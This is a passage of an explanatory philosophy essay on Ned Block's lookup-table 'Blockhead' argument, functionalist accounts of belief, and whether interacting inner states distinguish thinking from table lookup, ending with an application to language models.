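# Interacting internal states as the difference between thinking and table lookup

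## How could a machine converse without thinking?

A lookup table pairs each possible input with a stored output, so a machine can answer by finding the matching entry. With a large enough table, a machine could in principle hold a sensible conversation on any topic. Most philosophers who have considered such a machine deny that it would think. A common explanation is that thinking requires inner states that interact to produce what the thinker says, and that a table has none. The example dates from the 1950s and became famous through Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It is being discussed again because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now converse well enough to pass for people.

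### The Turing test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a question about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to say which is which. The interrogator may ask about anything; Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet and a chess problem. A machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick it out. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning.

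Machines reached that mark about 25 years late. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a human and an AI system side by side. When a prompt told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person familiar with internet culture, interrogators chose it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual human. Without the persona, they chose it 36% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that works by spotting key words, 23% of the time. The result depends on the set-up. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) removed the time limit, and only one participant misidentified the model, though it was the older GPT-4. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested imitation in Finnish, which the experimenters had expected to be harder, and found that judges performed at chance. Of their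 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

Passing the test may not prove that a machine thinks. Block points out that human judges can err in both directions. They may reject an intelligent machine because it sounds like a machine, or be fooled by simple tricks. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, for example, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to his program ELIZA in private. To avoid relying on fallible judges, Block asks whether it would be enough for thought if a machine's replies really were sensible, whatever anyone said to it.

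### Behaviourism, functionalism and input-output functionalism

Behaviourists try to reduce mental states to dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways given certain stimuli. On a simple version, to be thirsty is to be disposed to drink when offered water. The standard objection is that behaviour also depends on the rest of a person's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of someone who believes it will rain but leaves his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain.

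Functionalists answer this objection by defining mental states partly in terms of one another. On their view, a state is a pain or a belief because of its causal role, which consists of what causes it, how it affects other mental states, and what behaviour it leads to. Pain, for example, might be the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce wincing, the belief that something is wrong with the body, and a desire for the state to stop. The material makes no difference, so a silicon creature with a state in that role would be in pain.

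Input-output functionalism drops the requirement about other mental states. On this view, having a mind takes only the right connection between inputs and outputs, however the inside brings it about. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson set out the view in order to reject it in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, a chapter of their textbook on the philosophy of mind. They compare it to the way we classify amplifiers, where anything that turns a signal into a correspondingly bigger one counts, however it does so. The view still differs from behaviourism because it treats mental states as real inner causes. So if distant puppeteers produced all of a person's normal-seeming behaviour, an input-output functionalist would deny that the person had a mental life like ours.

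### The string-searcher and the tree-searcher

The usual objections to behaviourism show that a mind can exist without the matching disposition to behave, as in a paralysed person or someone playing dumb. They do not show that the behaviour can exist without the mind, which is what Block tries to show for intelligence. It is hard to see how an unintelligent thing could pretend, perfectly and indefinitely, to be intelligent. Block first gives the behaviourist the best definition he can find, which is that conversational intelligence is "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any sequence of remarks. He writes "capacity" because a paralysed person keeps that, and "intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people. He then describes a machine that has this capacity but, he argues, does not think.

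To build the string-searcher, a very large team of programmers starts with every string of sentences that people could type in an hour. This set is finite because typists have a limited speed and keyboards a limited number of keys. The programmers keep only the strings that read as a conversation in which the second party makes sense throughout, and put them on a tape. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one of those, and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is up.

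The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) gives a sample conversation in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. The judge opens with "It's so sunny today." The machine finds a string on its tape that starts with that sentence and types the string's next sentence, "Gee, the forecast was for rain." The judge answers, "Yes, I lied." The machine then finds a string that starts with exactly these three sentences and types its fourth, "I guess I pass the first part of the test!" The reply suits the judge's joke, but nothing in the machine worked out that the judge had been lying.

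The tree-searcher does the same with less repetition. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark. Under that reply they list everything the judge could type next, write one reply to each of those, and so on. The remark about the sun now appears once, with the forecast below it and every possible response to the forecast, including "Yes, I lied", below that. A conversation is one path from the top of the tree to the bottom. McDermott notes that the judge's remarks determine which replies the machine has already given, so the key can omit those replies. If the judge has typed *j*₁, *j*₂, …, *j*ₖ, the machine's next sentence is the entry *T*(*j*₁, *j*₂, …, *j*ₖ).

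To make the entries convincing, the programmers should imitate a particular person. Block proposes his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has sat her at a teletype to answer silly questions. Block's later *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* calls her Aunt Bubbles and gives a few of her lines. Asked to explain general relativity, she says, "Ask my nephew, he's the professor." The programmers also have to prepare for gibberish, since the judge may type anything. If the judge types a row of x's and y's, she says her nephew had warned her about weird messages.

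Block concludes that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" because all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. If it produces a clever pun, they can say which of their colleagues thought of it. Block argues that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, even though it too owes its abilities to programmers, just as children have their own intelligence whatever they owe to their parents. In the conversing machine, however, a person composed each sentence it produces. McDermott disputes Block's conclusion but concedes that almost everyone who hears the argument accepts it.

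In a footnote, Block argues that the machine would be just as unintelligent even if it had come into being by a cosmic accident, without any programmers, because its information processing would be just as elementary. This is the thought behind psychologism, his name for the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent "depends on the character of the internal information processing that produces it". According to this doctrine, two systems could be alike in everything they do, and everything they would do given different stimuli, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all because they process those stimuli differently. The doctrine rules out at least one way of producing behaviour as unintelligent, but it doesn't require all thinkers to work as humans do. Block readily accepts that there could be intelligent Martians whose internal processing is quite different from ours.

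### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Block raises the size of the table as an objection to his own argument. The psychologist George Miller and colleagues had estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block assumes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of these also make sense. An hour-long test would take perhaps 100 such sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than there are particles in the universe. The tree is smaller, since only the judge's remarks multiply its branches. If the judge contributes 50 of the 100 sentences, the same figures give 10⁷⁵⁰ paths, which is still too many to store.

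Block answers that his argument needs only logical possibility. The behaviourist's definition is a claim about the concept of intelligence, so one coherent case of sensible replies without intelligence is enough to refute it, whether or not anyone could build such a machine. He adds that if laws of nature forbid the table, they are laws of physics about how much information fits in a given space and how fast it can travel. In a universe of infinitely divisible matter, the tapes might fit inside a head without any change in human psychology.

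This reply works well against a definition of thinking but less well against a practical test. Jack Copeland, introducing a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, points out that Turing offered a criterion for thinking and expressly did not offer a definition. Copeland also traces the table back to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who in 1956 described a machine that looks up each response in a "dictionary". In his view, such a machine shows only that something could pass the test without thinking in a world very unlike ours, which Turing never needed to deny. This seems right as a reading of Turing, but it doesn't answer Block's main point. If the table is possible at all, the claim that conversational intelligence is nothing more than sensible conversation is false, whether or not Turing held it.

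A defender of the definition might instead amend it, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett urged Block to consider. Intelligence would then be the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, which would exclude the table. But the added condition concerns what happens inside the system, so anyone who adds it has already accepted psychologism. Block makes a similar point about the table's time limit. People also stop eventually. A defender could say that people would go on for ever if they had unlimited memory and never got bored, but that distinguishes between parts of the mind, which a behaviourist may not do.

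### A table for a whole life

In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson extend the example from a machine that only types to everything a person does, starting with chess. Suppose that grandmasters write down the best answer to every legal opening move, then to every legal continuation, and so on. Anyone with the resulting tree could play well by looking up each move, without any skill at chess. A similar tree could be written for a person, Jones. A body can distinguish only so many impacts on its surface and make only so many different movements, so the possibilities at each moment are finite. The top row of the tree lists every combination of pressure, light, gravity and so on that could strike Jones's body at the first moment of life. The next row gives what Jones would do in each case, and the row after that lists every input that could follow. The tree continues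 for about 150 years' worth of inputs, long enough to cover Jones's whole life.

A body that looks like Jones's, with this tree on a chip inside it, is Jones's Blockhead twin. (Jackson's label "Blockhead" is now also the usual name for Block's typing machine.) The twin would behave as Jones would in any situation, and no one controls it from outside. Yet Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson hold that it has no mental life. If they are right, input-output functionalism is false, because the twin has every connection between input and output that the view requires.

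They defend trusting an intuition about so strange a creature on the grounds that it extends what we already say about ordinary cases. We say, for example, that someone who can find square roots only by looking them up does not fully understand what a square root is. This supports the intuition only partly, because the person with the table can still think in other ways. Going from missing one piece of understanding to having no thoughts at all is a large step, and it requires an account of what the twin lacks.

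### The missing "richness"

The same account would be useful for language models. They learn from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and can reproduce stretches of that text, so an impressive answer may be copied from it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) therefore take as their null hypothesis that these models are mere Blockheads, a default assumption that evidence could overturn, and argue that the models are more than that.

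Block says the table lacks the "richness" of information processing that intelligence requires, but he can't fully explain what richness is. He suggests it may have to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and wishes he could say more. He argues that one could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips are alive without having a theory of life. That is a fair way to refute a definition, but it is little help in deciding whether a new machine is intelligent when it is clearly unlike both a toaster and a human being.

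The amount of processing alone is unlikely to be what separates thinking from table lookup. Block imagines a computer that predicts your replies by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. It would do a huge amount of processing, but he still thinks it arguable that the computer has no intelligence. He discusses a related device, a robot run by a small person with a manual of your psychology, and notes that the causal relations among its states do not mirror those among our mental states. Earlier in the paper, with thanks to the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, he mentions the view that intelligence consists in having beliefs, desires and similar states that change in certain ways in response to one another and to sensory input. He does not connect this view with richness, but it suggests one answer to his open question, which is that the table lacks inner states that act on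 one another between the remark and the reply.

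## What does functionalism require of inner states?

The idea that a thinker needs inner states that act on one another is older than Block's machine. It goes back to an argument against behaviourism that the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach made in the 1950s, about what it takes to define a belief or a desire.

### Why beliefs and desires need each other

A behaviourist might say that wanting an ice cream cone is just being disposed to grasp one when somebody offers it. In *What Is Functionalism?*, Block (2007) points out that a person who wants a cone will grasp it only if she knows what it is. She will leave it alone if she thinks it is a tube of axle grease, or if she cares more about not owing anyone a favour. The behaviourist can add "other things being equal", but Block observes that the behaviourist can spell out that phrase only by mentioning the person's other mental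 states, which the definition was meant to do without.

The same goes for beliefs. Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Materialism, Then and Now*, quotes Geach's reply to the behaviourist Gilbert Ryle, who had written about a gardener's "rain-expecting behaviour". Geach objects that Ryle tacitly assumed the gardener wants the garden to do well. A disgruntled gardener who wanted it ruined would expect the same rain but act differently. Geach also mentions Samuel Johnson, who did penance in Uttoxeter market-place and may have begun by standing bareheaded until a threatened shower fell. Nobody could recognise that as expecting rain without knowing that Johnson wanted to do penance.

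Godfrey-Smith rejects the reply that each belief has a normal effect on behaviour, which other mental states sometimes block. Two people who both believe that Baltimore is in Maryland may behave in indefinitely many different ways. They may even give different answers on a quiz show with a million dollars at stake, if one of them suspects a trick or thinks the money would corrupt her. The closest a single belief comes to a disposition, he suggests, is a mathematical function that takes in much of the rest of a person's psychology and gives out a disposition to behave.

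We need desires to say what a belief does, and vice versa. Defining them one at a time would therefore be circular, but we can avoid this by defining them all together.

### Lewis's definition by causal role

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, uses a detective story to explain how terms can be defined by roles. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. Among other things, X was once Body's partner, Y set a time bomb, and X gave Z a lead pipe. The listeners have never heard these three names before, but they can follow the story because it gives each name a role. If they then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. The roles connect the conspirators with familiar things, such as the bomb, and also with each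 other, so nobody could fill X's role without a Z to take the pipe.

Lewis proposes that we treat our everyday understanding of the mind as a story of this kind. The method has four steps.

1. Collect the platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and bodily responses cause one another. Keep only those that are common knowledge. A typical platitude has the form: someone who is in such-and-such mental states and receives such-and-such a stimulus tends to go into certain further mental states and to respond in certain ways.
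2. Join the platitudes into one long sentence, *T*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ), where *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the names of the mental states.
3. Replace the names with variables and say that some states fit them: ∃*x*₁ … ∃*x*ₙ *T*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). Philosophers call this the theory's Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey.
4. Define each mental state as whatever occupies its place in the set of states that makes this sentence true.

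The Ramsey sentence avoids the circularity because it contains no mental words, only words for stimuli, responses and causal relations, plus variables for the states in between. In a later paper, *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis calls such a definition "a package deal". He requires only that most of the platitudes be true, and he lets the names refer to states that come near enough to fitting the definition. But if nothing came near, none of the names would refer to anything, and there would be no beliefs, desires or pains.

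A small example shows what the method requires of inner states. According to Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, a state counts as believing "if P then Q" partly because it tends to make someone who also believes P believe Q as well. Let P be that today is Sunday and Q that the library is shut. A miniature theory of someone's mind might then consist of four platitudes:

- Looking at the calendar tends to cause the belief that today is Sunday.
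- Reading the sign on the library door tends to cause the belief that if today is Sunday, the library is shut.
- These two beliefs together tend to cause the belief that the library is shut.
- The belief that the library is shut tends to cause the answer "yes" when someone asks whether it is shut.

The fourth platitude is too simple, since it ignores people who want to mislead the questioner, but a fuller theory could include their desires. To get the Ramsey sentence, we put variables in place of the beliefs. There are states *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ such that looking at the calendar tends to cause *x*₁, reading the sign tends to cause *x*₂, *x*₁ and *x*₂ together tend to cause *x*₃, and *x*₃ tends to cause the answer "yes". By this theory, a person believes that the library is shut if she has three states related in this way and is now in *x*₃. (For Lewis, belief is really a single state that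 relates people to propositions, so a full theory would have one general principle covering every P and Q.)

The third platitude connects the states only with each other, not with any stimulus or response. If we cared only about inputs and outputs, we could replace all four platitudes with the single claim that anyone who has looked at the calendar and read the sign tends to answer "yes". That would be true of the person, but also of a machine that stored the answer and had nothing inside it corresponding to the three beliefs.

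The third platitude also goes beyond what Chisholm and Geach showed. Their examples show that beliefs and desires jointly produce behaviour, but two states could do that without either changing the other, much as two keys can open a safe without affecting each other. In the library example, two states produce a third. Which of these relations a thinker needs is a further question, but on Lewis's method both go into the definition if both are common knowledge.

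### Intelligence as a second-order property

This fits the view of intelligence that Block credits to Shoemaker. Particular beliefs and desires are first-order mental states. On this view, intelligence is the second-order property of having first-order states that respond in the right ways to each other and to the senses, so no single belief makes a person intelligent. The person at the library shows intelligence because learning what day it is changes what she believes about the library.

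This view also lets the Chisholm-Geach argument apply to intelligence. The argument works for pain because different combinations of mental states can lead to the same behaviour. Someone in pain may groan, and so may someone who isn't in pain but badly wants to seem so. Intelligence is much harder to fake, so the argument hardly applies to it directly. But if intelligence consists in having beliefs and desires that change in the right ways, and behaviourists can't define beliefs and desires, they can't define intelligence either.

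Block does not rely on this argument, because a strict behaviourist would reject its starting point. Ryle held that having a disposition is not being in a particular state. For Ryle, a glass's brittleness is the fact that it breaks easily, not something that causes it to break. If beliefs were dispositions of this sort, they could not straightforwardly cause changes in one another. Block therefore argues against the definition behaviourists would be more likely to choose, the one about sensible replies.

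He does say in a footnote that his machine "has no mental states". If that is right, it immediately fails the second-order test, because it has no beliefs or desires to change. But someone who thinks the machine does have beliefs, stored in an unusual way, will ask why he denies it. He answers that its processing is too elementary, which again raises the question of what more it would need. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson try to answer that question.

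### Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's argument

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson begin with a chess player who plays well by doing whatever an expert says. This player shows an ability to follow instructions, and perhaps to recognise an expert, but no skill at chess. The grandmasters' tree of replies is the same advice in written form. If someone changes a rule, the whole tree may become useless. The grandmasters could add branches for every possible rule change, but the player would still be looking up moves, so inflexibility when rules change can't be the basic problem.

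The idea of an active node helps to state the basic problem. A node is a set of possible inputs, each stored with an output, and the active node is the one the machine will search when the next input comes. In the sample conversation about the weather, the machine has just said that the forecast was for rain. Its active node now lists everything the judge might type next, including "Yes, I lied", with one reply for each. When the judge types something, the machine gives the matching reply and another node becomes active.

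Their argument then runs as follows.

1. In a thinker, earlier thoughts cause later ones, and what the thinker thinks at any time depends partly on the content of what it thought before.
2. In a lookup tree, the active node governs the response to each input, and the only thing that changes over time is which node is active.
3. The contents of every node, both the possible inputs and the outputs next to them, were already in place before the first input arrived.
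4. So the machine's earlier nodes and inputs help to select the node that is active now, but they have no effect on what that node contains.
5. So the states that govern the machine's responses do not depend on one another in the way that a thinker's states do, and the machine is not a thinker.

For the first step, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson appeal to what we ordinarily say about rationality and intelligence. Believing that the Earth is flat is irrational for us because of what else we believe and what has happened to us, not in itself. Or suppose a brain scientist puts a probe into your brain and causes the crucial thought that lets you announce a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, a famous claim about prime numbers. Your announcement would be either a fluke or a sign of the scientist's intelligence, depending on why she inserted the probe, but it wouldn't be a sign of yours. In both cases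 we need to know where a thought came from to judge it.

They explain the fourth step with a recipe for roast duck that ends by telling the cook to turn to another recipe for the sauce. The duck recipe sends her to the sauce recipe but has no effect on what the sauce recipe contains. In thinking, by contrast, earlier thoughts shape the content of later ones.

Even a simple device's later abilities depend on its earlier state in a way that a lookup table's don't. A sundial can tell the time on Tuesday largely because of the state that let it tell the time on Monday. If Frankenstein makes a person on Monday, he doesn't have to do anything extra to provide for how that person will react on Tuesday, because the reaction results from what he made and what happens in between. But whoever makes a lookup table has to provide Tuesday's responses separately, one for every course that Monday might take.

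The fourth step is the most open to dispute. Which node is active depends on everything that has happened so far, and it determines how the whole machine will respond next. Critics reply that this is all the dependence a thinker needs.

### Explanations they reject

The argument is easy to confuse with a simpler one that Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson reject, that Blockhead has no intelligence because everything it will ever do is settled in advance. If determinism is true, everything people will ever do is also settled in advance. Quantum theory is indeterministic, but it is hard to see how adding random fluctuations could make an irrational decision rational.

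Their own argument also relies on something being settled in advance, but it differs in how the past leads to the future. If determinism is true, a person's state on Monday, along with what happens to her, brings about her state on Tuesday. In the table, Tuesday's node already exists on Monday, with its contents, and Monday's events only activate it. So determinism could be true without making us like Blockhead.

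They also reject two arguments that Blockhead is impossible. The first is that nobody could know every input that Jones might receive and how he would respond to each. They answer that there is a fact about how he would respond, whether or not anyone could discover it, and the example only requires that fact to be written on the chip. The second is that the tree would be too big. They reply, like Block, that the example tests a claim about concepts. They compare it with Twin Earth, a philosophers' example of a planet with a liquid that resembles water in every obvious way but isn't water. Twin Earth may also be impossible in practice, but it still helps to show that being water is different from being watery. And even if the objection about size were right, it would explain only why nobody will ever meet a Blockhead, not why a Blockhead would have no thoughts.

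### Why commonsense functionalism survives

Intelligence ought to be the easiest case for input-output functionalism. As Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson note, no special feeling goes with being intelligent, and we usually judge intelligence by how well someone deals with problems. So if Blockhead has all the right connections between inputs and outputs but still has no thoughts, input-output functionalism fails even in the case that should suit it best.

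Commonsense functionalism adds a condition on how beliefs develop. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think it is plausibly common knowledge, even if few people could put it into words, that beliefs develop from earlier beliefs and experiences, and that being rational depends on their developing in the right way. If so, these points are among the platitudes that define belief, and a commonsense functionalist can agree that Blockhead has no beliefs, because nothing in it plays the role those platitudes describe.

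Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson add a shorter argument for the same conclusion. We know by intuition, not experiment, that Blockhead has no thoughts, and commonsense functionalism is the version of functionalism that most closely follows clear intuitions about the mind. This argument proves less than the longer one. If functionalists could add a new platitude whenever an example caused trouble, no example could count against them. The longer argument avoids this problem because the cases of the flat Earth and the brain scientist are evidence, independent of Blockhead, that we already care about where thoughts come from.

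### Are Lewis and Armstrong input-output functionalists?

The philosopher Michael Pelczar puts Lewis on a different side from Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, he defends a version of input-output functionalism and presents Lewis and David Armstrong as its classic supporters. He counts Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson among the "mainstream functionalists", who hold that a system could have all the same inputs and outputs as a human brain and still have no mind because of how it is wired inside. If he is right about Lewis and Armstrong, they would have to accept that Blockhead has a mind.

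Pelczar's case is stronger for Armstrong. In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), Armstrong explains our idea of a mental state mainly as the idea of something in a person that is "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour". He adds that some mental states are also apt to result from certain stimuli. This formula does not mention other mental states. Pelczar concedes that Armstrong never explicitly identifies mental properties with input-output properties, but thinks the formula commits him to doing so. On Pelczar's reading, a brain has its power to cause behaviour because of how its outputs depend on its inputs, so two brains alike in that respect would have the same mental states, however different their wiring. Godfrey-Smith also considers the formula close to behaviourism. He argues that the Chisholm-Geach objection applies to it too, since a belief by itself is not apt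 to cause any particular behaviour.

Armstrong did not always keep to the formula. In a passage from the same book, quoted by Godfrey-Smith, he compares perceiving something to acquiring a key that one may never use. A baby who can see the difference between a green block and a blue one can treat them differently "if it should want to", which brings in the baby's desires. By 1977, in a passage quoted in *What Is Functionalism?*, Armstrong was saying that the concepts of purpose, perception and belief "must be introduced together or not at all", which is very close to Lewis's package deal. Pelczar's label therefore suits the 1968 formula better than Armstrong's views as a whole.

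On Pelczar's account, Lewis holds that a state of someone's brain is a belief if states of that kind normally give members of the person's population the bodily dispositions that we associate with the belief. This does not fit Lewis's texts, which repeatedly include the relations among the states. In *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966), he says that the causes and effects that define an experience may include other experiences. Whatever plays the role of an experience must then belong to a system of states with "the same pattern of causal connections with one another", as well as the same connections with stimuli and behaviour. That paper covers only experiences, such as pain, and leaves room for a different treatment of other mental states. But Lewis's 1972 paper covers mental states in general, and defines them by their causal relations to "stimuli, responses, and each other".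 In *Reduction of Mind*, he again includes how mental states change under the influence of other mental states.

In Lewis's theory, variables replace the mental terms, so the definitions describe mental states only by their causal links to inputs, outputs and each other. Block remarks that functionalism in this sense "could be said to reduce mentality to input-output structures", but the links between states are still part of the definition. Block's example is a drinks machine with two inner states, which can be of any nature provided that they are connected in the right way with the coins, the drinks and each other. Part of what defines the first state, for instance, is that a nickel moves the machine from that state into the second.

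Pelczar could also point out that in *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis lets a state have a mental name if it plays the role well enough, and accepts that the boundary is vague. (Lewis also says he does not know whether he is a functionalist, because people disagree so much about what the word means.) A system could therefore lack some of the usual connections between beliefs and still have beliefs. But if no supposed belief in a system ever helped to cause another, those states would lack a large part of the role that everyone knows beliefs play. So on Lewis's definitions, Blockhead has no mind if its inner states lack these connections.

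## Which inner states have to affect which?

The demand for inner states that act on one another can mean at least four things. In the library example, two beliefs that a person holds at the same time produce a third. In Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's argument, what someone thinks now depends on what she thought before. Philosophers of language have described a single state that lies behind many separate abilities. The philosopher David Chalmers has described a total state with parts that affect one another. A machine can have some of these features without the others, so we need to know which features thinking is supposed to require.

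### Three adding machines

Three simple machines illustrate the differences. Each takes three digits from 0 to 9 and always gives their correct total.

- The flat table receives the three digits together and finds the matching entry. It has 1,000 entries, one for each sequence of digits. Next to "4, 5, 3" is the answer 12.
- The tree receives the digits one at a time. The first digit takes it to one of 10 nodes and the second to one of 100. Each of those 100 nodes has ten answers, one for each possible third digit, so the tree also stores 1,000 answers.
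- The adder receives the digits one at a time but stores no answers. It has a tens wheel and a units wheel, like an old mileage counter. Each digit turns the units wheel forward by that many places, and whenever the units wheel passes from 9 to 0, it pushes the tens wheel on by one. After two digits the wheels show a running sum from 0 to 18, and after the third they show the answer.

The adder shows 9 after "4, 5" and also after "3, 6". The tree has a separate node for each pair, although both nodes give the same answer. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, so the tree has ten nodes where the adder has one state. The adder keeps less information than the tree, since you can tell which two digits came in from the tree's node but not from the adder's wheels.

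The tree and the adder both have intermediate states, which are internal conditions that the input causes and that help cause the output. So having intermediate states isn't enough to distinguish thinking from lookup. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) repeats a similar complaint by the philosopher William Ramsey, that machine-learning researchers call almost any causal link between a network's input and output a "representation". If the word covers all of them, it no longer helps explain what a network does.

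### Dependence over time

A system has dependence over time if the content of its later states results from the content of its earlier states, together with whatever happens in between. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson defend this version. The flat table lacks this dependence because it answers in one step. On their view, the tree lacks it too. A 4 followed by a 5 activates the node "4, 5", but the ten answers at that node were there before either digit arrived. The adder has it, because its wheels show 9 as a result of having shown 4 and then turned five places.

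Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson use "the content of a state" to mean its input-output profile, which is what the machine would do in that state for each possible input. The way the adder's wheels work settles its profiles in advance, including that 9 and 3 will give 12, but nobody had to write those results down. A fourth machine looks up each new running sum in a small table of 190 entries, one for each combination of a sum from 0 to 18 and a digit. It goes through the same running sums as the adder, including a single state for 9, but it fails Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's test because each state's row of ten results existed from the start. So dependence over time concerns how a machine gets from one state to the next, which can't be determined from a list of its states.

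A longer sum shows the difference between the machines. Yetman points out that a multiplication table up to 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. Similarly, to add four digits, the flat table and the tree each need 10,000 new answers, and the small table needs 90 more entries for running sums from 19 to 27. The wheels can add the fourth digit without any change. Whether a machine can handle a longer sum is good evidence about how it works, but not proof, since someone could have filled in the extra entries beforehand.

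### Joint production

In joint production, two or more distinct inner states together produce an output or a further state that none of them would have produced without the others. The library example has this form.

The adder also has joint production. Suppose its running sum is 17 and the next digit is 5. The answer, 22, begins with a 2 because the tens wheel was at 1 and the units wheel was at 7, high enough that adding 5 carried a 1 to the tens wheel. If either wheel alone had been at 0, the answer would have begun with a 1.

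The tree has only one inner state at a time, its active node. The node combines with the next digit, but that digit is an input. This is a weak reason to say that the tree isn't thinking, because its builder could easily add a second inner state. If the tree kept each new digit in a small memory before searching for it, the node and the stored digit would be two inner states that jointly produced the answer. The flat table could likewise keep its three digits in three separate places.

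Joint production is therefore so easy to arrange that it cannot by itself explain what a lookup table lacks. The belief that today is Sunday can also combine with many other beliefs, such as the belief that buses run less often on Sundays, so it helps to produce many different conclusions.

### A shared cause

A system has a shared cause if a single inner state or mechanism helps produce many different outputs that have something in common. The standard example comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who in 1981 imagined a language with only 100 sentences, each combining one of ten names with one of ten predicates. The name "a" stands for John and "b" for Harry, while "F" means bald and "G" means happy, so one sentence means that John is bald and another that Harry is happy.

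We can describe what a speaker of this language knows as a list that gives the meaning of each of the 100 sentences separately. We can also describe it as a structured theory with 21 rules: ten for the names, ten for the predicates and one for combining them. Each sentence has the same meaning under both descriptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* explains that this is a general difficulty for the idea that speakers know a theory of their language, because different sets of rules can have the same consequences for whole sentences. Asking speakers won't show which description is right either, because any such knowledge is tacit, meaning that they use it without being able to say what it is.

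Evans's solution was to look for causes. According to the blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), he took tacit knowledge of a theory to be a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own rule in the theory. A speaker who knows the list has 100 separate dispositions, and a speaker who knows the structured theory has 20. The two speakers should then differ in how they gain and lose sentences:

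- In learning, a structured speaker who picks up a new name from one or two sentences should understand it with all ten predicates. A speaker with a list has to learn each new sentence separately.
- In damage, a structured speaker who loses the name "a" loses all ten sentences about John and keeps the other 90. A speaker with a list can lose one of the sentences about John and keep the other nine.

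The adding machines differ in the same way. If we erase one entry of the flat table, it fails on one sum. If we erase the tree's node for "4, 5", the tree fails on ten sums but still gets every sum that begins "3, 6" right. If a fault stops the adder from holding a 9 after the second digit, the adder fails on all 100 sums whose first two digits add up to 9.

The tree's result is partial because one of its nodes serves ten different sums. The philosopher Martin Davies, who developed Evans's idea, allows for this by asking about a shared cause only relative to a pattern. The tree has a shared cause relative to the pattern "begins with 4, 5", but not relative to "the first two digits add up to 9", which is the pattern that matters for addition.

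Davies also showed that damage can be misleading evidence of structure. He imagined a speaker whose brain stores the meanings of all 100 sentences separately, in a grid of ten rows and ten columns. The memory cells depend on two kinds of nutrient, and when the supply fails, the speaker loses a whole group of sentences together, such as all those with the same name. The loss looks just like damage to a structure, even though the speaker has only a list. Davies explains that the nutrient supply is not sensitive to the information in the cells.

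He therefore added a test of revision. Suppose a speaker learns that "a" stands for Jim, not John. A structured speaker changes one rule, which changes the meanings of all ten sentences containing "a". The speaker with the grid has to correct ten cells, because a failure of nutrients can wipe out a group of meanings but can't correct them.

Revision can also distinguish theories that are almost the same. A third theory of Evans's language has only 20 rules, because it builds the rule for combining words into each of the ten predicates. Suppose the language changed so that attaching a predicate to a name denied that the predicate applied to the thing named. A speaker with 21 rules could adjust by changing one rule, but a speaker with 20 would have to change ten.

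The 2020 blog post argues that revision may not solve the problem, because some equally unintelligent arrangement might imitate the right pattern of revision. Davies has no full account of what makes a causal process sensitive to information. The post's objection is a fair reason not to treat any one test as conclusive. But an arrangement that matched a structure in how it learns, responds to damage and is revised would have to resemble that structure so closely that it is unclear what the arrangement would still lack.

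### Budding's application to language models

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies Davies's account to language models. Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge in a network:

1. Its inputs and outputs must have meanings.
2. Cases that share a pattern of meaning must also share a cause inside the network.
3. The inputs in those cases must have some property in common that leads the network to process them through that shared cause.

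Language models meet the first condition because they take in and produce text. To explain the second, Budding describes a small network that completes sentences about sights in Paris and Berlin. The network might have memorised each sentence separately, or it might process all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower through one component. If we change something inside the network, the change should affect only one sentence in the first case, but every sentence about the Eiffel Tower and none about the Brandenburg Gate in the second.

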